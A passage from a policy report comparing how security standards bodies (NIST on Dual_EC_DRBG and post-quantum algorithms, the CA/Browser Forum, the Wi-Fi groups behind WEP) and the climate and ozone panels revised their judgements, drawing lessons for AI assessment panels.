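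Poorer countries have the weakest voice. The IETF holds its three yearly meetings in different parts of the world, but has met only once in South America and never in Africa. Participants can join online, and the mailing lists are free, but taking part still requires following a technical argument in English for several years.

Hortense Jongen and Jan Aart Scholte interviewed more than 400 people involved in ICANN for *Inequality and Legitimacy in Global Governance* (2022). Many saw large inequalities of influence within ICANN, but this only weakly affected how legitimate they thought it was. The finding is somewhat reassuring for ICANN, but the interviewees had all chosen to take part. Someone in Malawi who had never heard of a policy on domain owners' data, or could not spend years of evenings debating it, would not have taken part and so would not be in the sample.

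## How have security standards bodies responded when new evidence showed a danger?

Online banking and Wi-Fi depend on security standards. They are a useful test of how standards bodies revise their judgements, because researchers can often demonstrate a flaw outright, which is rarely possible with a forecast about AI. In each case in the table, the evidence was public before the responsible body acted on it.

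| Standard | Trigger | Judgement | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual_EC_DRBG, for random numbers | Researchers show that a back door is possible, August 2007 | NIST keeps it as an option | 6 years | NIST advises against it in September 2013, after leaked documents |
| Web security certificates | Evidence builds up that stolen certificates keep working | Issuers reject shorter lifetimes, September 2019 | 1 year | Apple imposes the limit from September 2020 |
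| WEP, for Wi-Fi encryption | Researchers show how to recover the key, 2001 | Engineers agree to replace it | 3 years | New standard in June 2004, though many networks keep WEP for years |

### A random-number generator with a possible back door

Encryption needs numbers that an attacker cannot guess. Software usually makes them with a random-number generator, an algorithm that turns a short secret seed into a long stream of numbers. The generator keeps a secret value, its *state*, and uses it at each step to calculate an output and the next state. Anyone who learns the state can predict every later output and any keys made from those outputs.

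In June 2006 NIST, which later wrote the voluntary AI framework, published a standard containing four random number generators. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had designed one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG. It uses two fixed public points, $P$ and $Q$, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is not feasible. At each step the generator makes a secret number $r$, outputs most of one coordinate of $rQ$, and keeps a coordinate of $rP$ as its next state.

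Suppose the designer had first picked a secret number $d$ and then set $P = dQ$. In that case

$$d(rQ) = r(dQ) = rP$$

The designer can reconstruct $rQ$ from an output and multiply it by $d$ to get the next state. The generator omits 16 bits of each output, but an ordinary computer can try all 65,536 possibilities. $P$ and $Q$ look like any other pair of points to everyone else.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, who worked at Microsoft, presented this at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They showed that nobody outside the NSA could rule out that the agency knew $d$, though they did not accuse it of knowing. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) describes the generator as much slower than the alternatives and its output as less random. NIST kept it in the standard anyway. An appendix explained how users could make their own points, but companies that wanted government certification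 had to use the published ones.

NIST had also changed the algorithm that March. In the 2006 version, the back door was hard to exploit if the user mixed in extra input at each request, and the revision removed this obstacle. Critics discussed the algorithm's weakness for almost seven years before the cryptographer Tanja Lange noticed the change in January 2014, according to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, a page by researchers who studied the standard.

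In September 2013 newspapers reported, based on Edward Snowden's documents, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. Within days NIST advised against using the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, and it withdrew its support the following April. FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014) reported that few products used the generator, because experts had long suspected it. But RSA Security had made it the default in a toolkit for software developers, and Juniper Networks had used it in firewalls. In December 2015 Juniper disclosed that somebody had tampered with its code, and researchers found that the intruder had replaced the generator's constant $Q$, so a back door that one party may have built could be used by another.

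The 2007 evidence proved that a back door was possible, but not that one existed. NIST could have generated new points by a public method that ruled out a secret $d$ without settling that question. So few products used the algorithm that the change would have caused little disruption.

### What the 2014 review found

In April, NIST's director asked the agency's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, a standing group of outside advisers, to review how NIST made cryptographic standards. A panel of experts submitted individual reports in June, and the committee made its recommendations in July (NIST, 2014). The experts included Vint Cerf of Google, who helped design the internet, and a security director at Microsoft.

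The committee's report, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), drew on those individual reviews. According to NIST, the experts identified "several shortcomings and procedural weaknesses" that had allowed the algorithm to be included despite known concerns. According to Computerworld's summary of the findings, *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* (2014), NIST lacked its own expertise in some areas of cryptography and trusted the NSA too much.

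US law requires NIST to consult the NSA, so the committee could not tell NIST to stop doing so. It concluded that NIST must be able to assess the NSA's advice and "reject it when warranted", as quoted in Help Net Security's *NIST releases report on cryptography expertise*. The committee also asked for more technical staff and more involvement from universities and industry. NIST published its reply in February 2015 and removed the generator from the standard that June.

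A declaration of interests would not have helped here, because everybody knew that the NSA both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones. NIST knew of the conflict and had received the warning, but it had too few people who could judge for themselves which side was right.

### Inviting the attack first

NIST already had a better method. In 1997 it asked cryptographers worldwide to submit ciphers, then published the designs and invited everyone to attack them. The winning cipher, designed by two Belgians, became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which most encrypted traffic now uses.

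NIST did the same for *post-quantum cryptography*, methods that should withstand a future quantum computer. It issued the call for algorithms in 2016. FedScoop's *NIST releases three encryption standards to prepare for future quantum attacks* reports that NIST picked four algorithms in 2022 after a six-year competition. NIST published the first three standards in August 2024. Its *Workshops and Timeline* (2017) lists six conferences on the project between 2018 and 2025.

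Researchers published attacks on two of NIST's candidate algorithms before either became a standard, so NIST had no standard to withdraw. In February 2022 Ward Beullens, a cryptographer at IBM, showed that he could recover a secret key for the smallest version of Rainbow, a finalist for digital signatures, in a weekend on a laptop. That July NIST chose SIKE, a method for agreeing keys, for further study. Within a month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven had broken its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core.

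SIKE also shows the limits of open contests. Cryptographers examined it in the contest for almost five years before anyone applied to it the 1997 theorem that was key to breaking it. A candidate that survives years of public attack deserves some confidence, but perhaps less than the number of years suggests, because the attackers tend to know the same things.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, reported that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found a better attack on HAWK, a signature method in a later round of NIST's process. The attack cut the estimated work needed to recover a key for the smallest version from $2^{64}$ operations to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million, according to The Hacker News (2026). The larger versions remained impractical to attack, though the estimate for one of them fell from $2^{150}$ to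 $2^{108}$.

HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Qtonic Quantum, in *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS*, puts the interval at 17 hours, but notes that Anthropic had given the designers the attack in June, so they had weeks to check the mathematics in private. HAWK had already passed two rounds of expert review.

### The lattice results of November 2026

Four months later, an unreleased Claude model produced results relevant to standards already in use. The results concern *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Several encryption methods rely on the fact that it is very hard to find the grid point nearest to a given spot from a bad description of the grid. In a *structured* lattice, a short pattern generates the whole grid. This keeps keys small and calculations quick, but an attacker may be able to exploit the pattern. An *unstructured* lattice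 has no such pattern and needs larger keys.

Two of NIST's 2024 standards, ML-KEM for key agreement and ML-DSA for signatures, use structured lattices. Engineers are adding ML-KEM to TLS. About 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare's network now uses it, according to Martin (2026), *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*.

Anthropic published four papers on 30 November. One describes a quantum algorithm that solves some structured-lattice problems in *quasi-polynomial* time, meaning its running time grows far more slowly with problem size than that of any earlier attack. The other three strengthen the case for unstructured lattices.

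An attack whose number of operations grows more slowly with lattice size can still need more operations at the sizes people use. As an invented example, suppose the known attack takes $2^{n/4}$ operations for a lattice of size $n$, and the new one takes $2^{10(\log_2 n)^2}$.

| Size $n$ | Known attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | $2^{64}$ | $2^{640}$ |
| 4,096 | $2^{1024}$ | $2^{1440}$ |
| 8,192 | $2^{2048}$ | $2^{1690}$ |

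The new attack outperforms the earlier ones only in the last row. A system built at size 256 is no weaker than before, but its designers have lost one reason to think that a larger size would be much safer.

### Who sat on the review group, and what it concluded

The first outside judgement came from the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of 21 cryptographers that had been announced only the day before. CIRG says its members serve in a personal capacity. Most work at universities, including Dan Boneh at Stanford, Matthew Green at Johns Hopkins, and Yael Tauman Kalai, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Ryan Williams at MIT. Anthropic had sent its drafts to several of them, and to the US government, on 16 November, so they had two weeks to read them.

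CIRG concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the new attack needs vastly more computation against ML-KEM and ML-DSA than known attacks, which are already infeasible by a wide margin. The new attack would need far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations to break even the smallest versions. Anthropic had found no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, or in quantum attacks on unstructured lattices.

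The attack's advantage appears as the size of each structured component grows. ML-KEM and ML-DSA fix that size at 256 and reach higher security levels by adding components, which steeply increases the resources the new attack needs. The group therefore advised users to choose the highest security level their systems can support.

It also said that the attack will probably improve in the near future, and that it is an open question whether the improvements will reduce the work needed to break real systems. In the meantime, it recommended that organisations keep moving to post-quantum methods, combine schemes based on different mathematics, and build systems that let them replace a scheme quickly. It urged NIST to standardise more varied designs even if they are less efficient. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) notes that NIST has already picked HQC, which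 uses different mathematics, as a backup to ML-KEM. The advice to combine schemes gives some support to the engineers who object to using ML-KEM alone in TLS.

The group is fairly but not completely independent. Group member Vadim Lyubashevsky manages the cryptography group at IBM, which developed the algorithms behind both standards, according to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. He told ITPro that he had co-written the assessment. The Block reported in *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026) that Chris Peikert is chief scientific officer at Algorand, a blockchain company, although the group's own list gives only his university. Mediasat's *Cryptographers form a group to help respond if internet encryption is broken* (2026) pointed out that when the group launched, its website did not explain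 how it would choose cases or whether it had any formal authority.

These ties matter less than they would on a drug committee, because Anthropic published its papers and computer-checked proofs, and a cryptographer who showed that the group had underestimated the attack would become famous for it. Excluding Lyubashevsky would have removed someone who knows the standards as well as anybody, but the group could still have explained who drafted which part.

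### NIST's answer, and the evidence nobody can see

On 3 December NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards. Anthropic had said that the results lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices. These positions are compatible because NIST was judging the standards at the sizes people use, while Anthropic was judging where research might lead.

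NIST did change its mind about timing. In October, its staff finished the agency's guide to the transition, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). Six weeks later, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*, NIST promised a faster timeline for retiring the older algorithms that a quantum computer could break, but gave no dates. An executive order from June had set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the government's most important systems.

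Another reason, besides Anthropic's papers, was the NSA's warning on 2 December that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The next day, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had learned of this discovery through classified channels and confirmed that it was new, valid and unrelated to the lattice papers. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the centre's technology chief would not name the algorithms. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz cites press reports and attributes the warning to unpublished findings at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

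The secrecy makes sense, because publication would help attackers until operators have upgraded. But it means that outsiders can check the reassuring judgement about lattices and have to take the alarming one on trust. NIST cited the NSA's warning along with Anthropic's papers, so its new timeline will rest partly on evidence that few people can examine. Bad faith is less likely than it was in 2006, because the NSA is now pushing for stronger encryption. But the 2014 review's condition still applies, and NIST's own cryptographers need enough access to the evidence to disagree.

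Some people also complained that Anthropic had held back the lattice papers too long. Rumours had spread for about two weeks, including false claims that somebody had broken RSA, an older and widely used method. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, asked afterwards why it had fallen to people like him to reassure the public, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne saw little reason to keep a harmless result secret for so long, The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption* reported. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) blamed the commentators and argued that they should have waited, but noted the irony that the review group's launch had itself fed the rumours.

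Two weeks seems reasonable for checking a result this difficult. Anthropic could have avoided much of the trouble by publishing one sentence saying that the work did not threaten any system in use, as soon as the reviewers were sure of that.

### The browsers and the certificate issuers

A standards body can also have good evidence and fail to act because the people a change would burden hold the votes. When someone opens a hospital's website, their browser checks a *certificate*, a file confirming that the encryption key the browser received belongs to that site. Companies called certificate authorities, or issuers, check that the site controls its address and sign the certificate. A thief who copies the site's private key can impersonate the hospital until the certificate expires.

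The issuer can revoke the certificate early, but this often fails because site owners don't ask for it and many browsers accept a certificate when they cannot check whether it has been revoked. In April 2014 a bug called Heartbleed let attackers steal private keys from a large share of the web's servers. Researchers found that three weeks after the bug was disclosed, more than 73% of the vulnerable certificates had not been replaced and more than 87% had not been revoked.

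A shorter certificate lifetime limits the damage from a stolen key even if nobody notices the theft. If a thief steals a key at a random moment, nobody revokes the certificate, and the site changes its key at each renewal, the stolen key works for half the certificate's lifetime on average. That is about 412 days under the 825-day limit that applied in 2019, and 23.5 days under a 47-day limit.

Certificate issuers and browser makers write the rules together in the CA/Browser Forum. A ballot passes only if two-thirds of the voting issuers and a majority of the voting browser makers support it, so either group can block it.

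| Vote | Proposal | Issuers | Browser makers and similar companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Cut the limit from 825 to 398 days | 11 for, 20 against, 2 abstained | 7 for, none against |
| April 2025 | Cut it in stages from 398 to 47 days | 25 for, none against, 5 abstained | 4 for, none against |

The issuers who opposed the 2019 ballot said that many customers replaced certificates by hand and would have twice the work for little benefit. The objection was fair, since a hospital with hundreds of machines may have one person replacing certificates, and a forgotten certificate takes a service offline. But patients had no vote on the ballot, even though a stolen key could expose their records.

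Apple overturned the Forum's formal decision within a year, without needing anyone's agreement. In February 2020 it announced that its products would reject new certificates issued on or after 1 September 2020 if they were valid for more than 398 days. Issuers could not sell certificates that iPhones rejected, so the limit took effect everywhere, and Google and Mozilla adopted it too.

Apple then returned to the Forum in October 2024 with a first draft that would have cut the limit on certificate lifetimes to 45 days in 2027. After objections, the ballot that passed the following April set a limit of 200 days from March 2026, 100 days from March 2027 and 47 days from March 2029. By the time of the vote, more websites had software that renewed certificates automatically, which weakened the old objection.

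The vote of 25 to none makes the issuers look more convinced than they were. They knew that the browser makers could impose a limit anyway, and voting in favour gave them some influence over the dates, which gained them two years. Still, the outcome depended on four browser makers, and nobody can appeal against their decisions. Most of the major browser makers used the same power in October 2026 to block eight certificates from the Indian issuer eMudhra because of weak keys, according to Mediasat. In these cases, they used the power to protect users, but nothing in the Forum's rules would have stopped Apple from imposing a bad limit just as quickly.

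### WEP

Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP) was part of the first Wi-Fi standard, which the engineering association IEEE published in 1997. To encrypt each packet, a device combines the network's key with a 24-bit number and uses the result to generate a stream of apparently random bits, which it mixes with the message. It sends the 24-bit number unencrypted so that the receiver can generate the same stream.

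There are only about 16.8 million such numbers. If devices choose them at random, there is an even chance of a repeat after about 4,800 packets, which takes a few seconds on a busy network. Two packets with the same number use the same stream, and an eavesdropper can cancel it out. If the encrypted packets are $C_1$ and $C_2$ and the messages are $M_1$ and $M_2$, then

$$C_1 \oplus C_2 = M_1 \oplus M_2$$

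where $\oplus$ is the operation that mixes the bits. If the eavesdropper can guess one message, the other follows.

Nikita Borisov, Ian Goldberg and David Wagner published this and other flaws in early 2001. That August, Scott Fluhrer, Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir showed that some of the 24-bit numbers leak information about the key. Within weeks, other researchers used the method to recover a real network's key, and free software soon let anyone do it. Any cryptographer who had reviewed the draft in the 1990s would probably have spotted the repeated streams, but the committee had sought little outside review.

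The IEEE group then worked on a replacement for WEP, but most existing devices could not run the stronger cipher it wanted. So in 2003 the Wi-Fi Alliance, a trade group of manufacturers, certified part of the unfinished standard as WPA, which many old devices could run after a software update. The full standard followed in June 2004, and from March 2006 the Alliance required it in new products that carried its logo.

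Neither body could do anything about the equipment people already owned. Intruders who broke into the American retailer TJX from 2005 took data from at least 45 million payment cards. Canadian privacy regulators later found that the company had been too slow to replace WEP. The card companies had more power over shops, which can face penalties or lose the right to take cards if they break the companies' security rules. The companies' standards council told shops to stop using WEP by 30 June 2010, nine years after researchers had broken it.

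### What made correction fast or slow

Publishing a flaw did not always lead to a quick fix. Researchers warned publicly about Dual_EC_DRBG, with a proof anyone could follow, but NIST left it in place for six years because its main source of expertise was the agency that had designed it. Researchers also published attacks on WEP, and many independent experts agreed about them, but no one could make shops buy new equipment. Most certificate issuers voted against shorter certificate lifetimes, but the change still happened within a year because Apple could enforce it.

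The quickest corrections in the record, SIKE and HAWK, are a slightly unfair comparison because nobody depended on either algorithm, so dropping it affected only its designers. An open contest helps by bringing such discoveries forward to a time when they are easy to act on. Once a standard is in use, the speed of correction depends much more on whether somebody can require the change and whether users' equipment can be updated. Browser makers can update a billion devices in weeks, but a Wi-Fi card from 1999 might never run the new cipher at all.

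AI helps people find flaws faster, but someone still has to check them. Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate* reports that in the July work on AES, Claude took about a week to develop an improved attack on a weakened version of the cipher, and two researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident that it was right. If findings arrive faster than people can check them, NIST and its outside reviewers will have to choose which to examine first.

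Peikert wants AI companies to give academic cryptographers their strongest models and to publish failed attacks as well as successful ones. Failed attacks are useful evidence because they show which systems resisted and how much effort the attackers spent. By contrast, The Standard, citing The Information, reported that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's models to attack encryption because a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

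Chen's worry is reasonable, because having a working attack on a system in use is dangerous, even for a company that means to report it. But stopping the search does not remove the flaw, and a rival or a government may find it without telling anyone. AI companies could reduce the danger by concentrating on candidates that no one uses yet, as Anthropic did with HAWK, and by agreeing in advance with NIST and outside cryptographers on whom to tell first about an attack on anything else.

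## What do the climate and ozone panels show about scheduled reassessment?

Governments arranged for scientists to reassess the evidence on global warming and the ozone layer every few years, whether or not anything dramatic had happened, whereas standards bodies mostly revise a cipher after somebody has broken it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has worked this way since 1988 and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2007. The panels that serve the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy ozone, are much less famous, but governments have acted on their reports far more readily.

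### Why designers of AI panels look to the IPCC

In 2018 Canada and France proposed an international AI panel modeled on the IPCC. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggested a "Commission on Frontier AI" and listed the climate, biodiversity and ozone panels as possible models. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), whose title refers to a large AI research conference, also took its guidance on process from the IPCC.

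The IPCC's appeal is that governments settle the questions and approve the summary, and scientists judge the evidence. Oweke argues in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that too much government involvement makes a panel lose its scientific credibility, while too little makes its findings irrelevant to policymakers.

Hundreds of unpaid experts review published research for the IPCC, which does no research of its own. They write three reports, on the physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on cutting emissions, followed by a shorter synthesis. The procedures of the IPCC (2013) set out the stages of this process.

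1. Scoping. Experts draft an outline. Governments, meeting as the Panel, agree on the scope, schedule and budget.
2. Authors. Governments and observer organisations nominate people, and an elected group of scientists called the Bureau chooses among them. It has to balance opinions, regions, gender, and newcomers against old hands.
3. First review. Outside experts comment on the first draft, normally for eight weeks.
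4. Second review. Governments and experts comment on the next draft for at least eight weeks. Two to four review editors per chapter check how the authors handle the comments.
5. Approval. Governments send written comments on the summary for policymakers, then go through it line by line with the authors present. They accept the long report as a whole.

The IPCC keeps its drafts confidential while the work goes on, then publishes them with every comment and the authors' responses. The chairs of the EU's AI code instead published drafts as they went and did not answer comments one by one.

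A whole cycle takes six to seven years, longer even than AI100's five, and no AI panel has copied that calendar.

Line-by-line approval is the most unusual stage. The IPCC (2021) defends it as a way to make each statement clear and unambiguous. The authors can reject a change that contradicts their chapters, but they can't stop governments from leaving things out. In 2014 Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had led a chapter on international cooperation, complained that governments had deleted almost 75% of the summary's text on the subject. The chapter kept its full text, but few ministers read the chapters.

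The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), a review by an organisation of national science academies, found that approval sessions often end with an all-night meeting. Delegates with the most stamina, or countries with large delegations, can therefore have the most influence. According to *Politics of approval*, a scholarly chapter on these sessions, governments often receive the final draft a day or even an hour before the session opens.

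In return, governments are supposed to feel bound by a text they have approved, but the evidence that they do is mixed. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at UN climate talks in Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report.

### What "likely" means

The IPCC's vocabulary for probability may be the easiest of its inventions for other panels to adopt. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) assigns a range of probability to each of seven terms.

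| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so a very likely event is also likely. But an outcome that requires two likely steps may not itself be likely. Suppose assessors think criminals will likely get hold of the hospital-hacking agent and, if they do, will likely break in. The chance of both could be as low as 0.66 × 0.66, or 44%. Mastrandrea and colleagues therefore tell authors to rate a cause and its effect separately.

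A second scale, running from "very low" to "very high" confidence, covers the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. Authors may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. Where evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should say so and give no probability. In September the UN Panel refused to give a probability for losing control of AI, which fits this rule well, though a fixed phrase would have let readers compare its judgment with the next report's.

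David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that members of the public read the IPCC's probability terms as much closer to 50% than the panel intended, and that printing the numbers beside the words helped.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn authors that groups converge on one view, become overconfident in it, and stay too close to the previous report's figures. They suggest that each author write down an estimate before discussion starts, much as the IDEA protocol requires.

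### The glaciers that would vanish by 2035

The IPCC wrote in its 2007 report on impacts that Himalayan glaciers would very likely disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. Its source was a 2005 report by the campaign group WWF. In January 2010, J. Graham Cogley and colleagues showed in the journal *Science* that the error probably came in part from a 1996 study that gave the date 2350 for glaciers outside the polar regions in general.

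Reviewers had a chance to catch the claim that the glaciers would vanish by 2035. The chapter on Asia drew 1,553 comments over two drafts, and the InterAcademy Council checked those on the glacier passage. Six experts read the passage in the first draft and raised no criticism. On the second draft, one reviewer noticed that one sentence had the glaciers vanishing by 2035 and the next had them still covering 100,000 square kilometres that year. The writing team's note on this comment reads "Missed to clarify this one". Another reviewer, Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University, pointed to research showing that some glaciers in the region were growing. The team replied that they couldn't get the papers and would consider them for the final version, but they left the claim in.

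India's government called the claim "a very drastic conclusion" in its comments on the draft summary and asked for a reference. The error didn't reach the summary, but it stayed in the chapter and in a technical summary, neither of which governments check line by line. That is a point in favour of government review, or at least of review by people with a strong local interest in the answer.

The IPCC (2010) admitted in January 2010, nearly three years after publication, that its estimates for Himalayan glaciers were "poorly substantiated" and that its standards had not been applied properly. The wider conclusion that the glaciers are losing mass stood. The UN and the IPCC then commissioned a review by the InterAcademy Council, which took about four months. The review's 12 members could trace the mistake comment by comment only because the IPCC had kept the whole record.

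The reviewers judged the process successful overall but asked for stronger review editors, written government comments before approval sessions, a small executive committee with three independent members, and faster responses to reported errors. They also found that some authors had attached "high confidence" to statements too vague to refute.

Between 2010 and 2013, the IPCC issued the new guidance on uncertainty, wrote a procedure for investigating errors, adopted a conflict-of-interest policy and required the written comments. It also created the executive committee but gave outsiders no seats on it. Review editors were still not fully independent, because under the 2013 rules the people responsible for a report continued to choose them, despite the InterAcademy Council's objection.

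### Do climate panels exaggerate or understate?

*Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), by Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues, reviewed studies comparing projections with later observations. It found that scientists had underestimated key effects more often than they had overestimated them, particularly in the IPCC's physical science reports. This contradicts critics who took the alarmist glacier claim as typical. The case studies included ozone loss over the Arctic and the possible collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet. Brysse and colleagues blamed professional norms. Scientists prize restraint, and a false alarm damages a reputation more than an underestimate does.

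The 2007 climate report projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The panel left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice sheets because it thought the science could not support a figure, but many readers took 59 centimetres as the worst case. The 2013 report included some of this acceleration and projected a rise of 26 to 82 centimetres, over slightly different dates.

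The counter-evidence mostly concerns temperature. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues tested 17 model projections published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the warming that followed, and 14 did after the researchers corrected for actual greenhouse gas emissions. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, projected about 0.3°C of warming per decade if emissions continued as usual. That was too high, largely because some emissions grew more slowly than the report assumed. Dutch government researchers found that the IPCC's 2007 summary on impacts emphasized harms more than the full report did.

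Caution therefore seems to result more from how panels treat things they can't quantify than from a general bias. Climate panels handled average temperature well, which physics constrains, but did less well on ice sheets, which they partly left out. AI panels have many more gaps like the one on ice sheets, and readers can easily mistake an omitted risk for a small one.

### The dispute over the next report

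Since 2024, governments have been trying to agree on when to publish the three reports of the seventh assessment. The schedule needs consensus, and approving it used to take minutes. In October 2026, a meeting in Addis Ababa became the sixth in a row to end without agreement, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026).

The argument is about the "global stocktake", a review of progress under the Paris Agreement held every five years, which ends at a UN summit in November 2028. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four timetables remaining at the end of the October meeting.

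| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions | Reports ready for the summit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | 3 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | 2 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | 1 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | 3 |

Under every option, the physical science report would be out by May 2028. The dispute is over the other two reports, which bear on who should pay for damage and who should cut emissions.

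Countries that want more time, including India, Saudi Arabia, Russia, China and Kenya, say that a rushed schedule shuts out poorer countries, whose scientists do IPCC work unpaid alongside other jobs. "If you have a process that goes very quickly … it wouldn't be inclusive," Kenya's representative, Joyce Kimutai, told Reuters in *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026). Russia also says that tying the science to a negotiation threatens scientific independence. Most European countries, the small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports before the summit, and some participants accuse the oil producers of stalling.

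The complaint about unpaid work is real, but it is a weaker reason for delay, because the least developed countries have less capacity than India or China and still want the faster schedule. Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026) reports a sensible compromise from Zambia, which proposed publishing on time while avoiding overlapping reviews and giving developing countries more support.

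On 4 December governments agreed on the IPCC's 2027 budget but postponed a decision on the timetable for its next assessment report, AR7, to a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026). The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had said that finishing the report by the end of 2028 required a decision before the end of 2026. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, called the IPCC's press release "optimistic" and even "misleading", according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). The IPCC is also short of money. The United States, which left in January, had provided 30% of all direct contributions to the IPCC over its history, according to Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is 'unprecedented' in IPCC history* (2025).

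The reliability of a scheduled reassessment depends on the rule that sets its schedule. The IPCC renegotiates its timetable by consensus every cycle, so a minority that dislikes the likely findings can delay them without disputing the science.

### How the ozone treaty tightens its own rules

Since 1990, the Montreal Protocol has required its parties to reassess its controls at least every four years and to convene expert panels at least a year before each reassessment. One panel covers the state of the ozone layer, another covers how ozone loss affects health and the environment, and a third covers the available technology and its cost. Governments don't approve the panels' reports line by line.

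The treaty also requires an *amendment* to add a new chemical, and an amendment binds only countries that ratify it. Tightening the limits on a chemical already covered takes an *adjustment*, which a country proposes at least six months before a meeting. If the parties can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can pass the adjustment, provided it includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting. The adjustment binds every party six months after the UN circulates it, without new ratification. The parties have always agreed by consensus, perhaps partly because they know a vote is possible.

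The first adjustment shows how this works. The 1987 text required developed countries to halve their production and consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam, by the late 1990s. Negotiators signed it before scientists had settled what caused the Antarctic ozone hole, which British researchers had reported in 1985. Aircraft measurements in the autumn of 1987 tied the hole to chlorine from CFCs.

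The new panels reported in 1989. The scientists found that even if every country obeyed the treaty, chlorine in the atmosphere would at least double over the next century. The technology panel concluded that industry could replace nearly all CFCs by 2000. The parties adjusted the limits in London in June 1990 and again in Copenhagen two years later.

| Meeting | Duty on developed countries for the main CFCs |
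|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Cut by half from mid-1998 |
| London, 1990 | End by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End by 1996 |

Delegates at the London meeting adopted the adjustment and an amendment covering further chemicals in the same week. The adjustment took effect in March 1991, but the amendment had to wait for 20 ratifications and took effect in August 1992.

Developing countries had about ten more years to comply and a fund to help pay for it. In its 2022 assessment, the scientific panel expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

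### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

By 2010 the ban on CFCs covered every country, and reported production of CFC-11, once common in insulating foam, was close to zero. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the level of CFC-11 in the air was falling only about half as fast as before 2012.

They could estimate emissions without asking any producer. If $B$ is the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere, $E$ the yearly emissions and $\tau$ the average time the gas survives (roughly 50 years), then

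$$\frac{dB}{dt} = E - \frac{B}{\tau}$$

Monitoring stations measure $B$ and how fast it changes, so $E$ is the only unknown. Part of the slowdown came from changes in air circulation. After allowing for that, the researchers concluded that emissions had risen by about a quarter, or 13,000 tonnes a year. The gap between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, which pointed to a source in the north, probably in eastern Asia.

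Two months later the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that Chinese foam makers had admitted using the gas. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. China's government inspected factories and destroyed illegal stocks. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to roughly their level before the rise.

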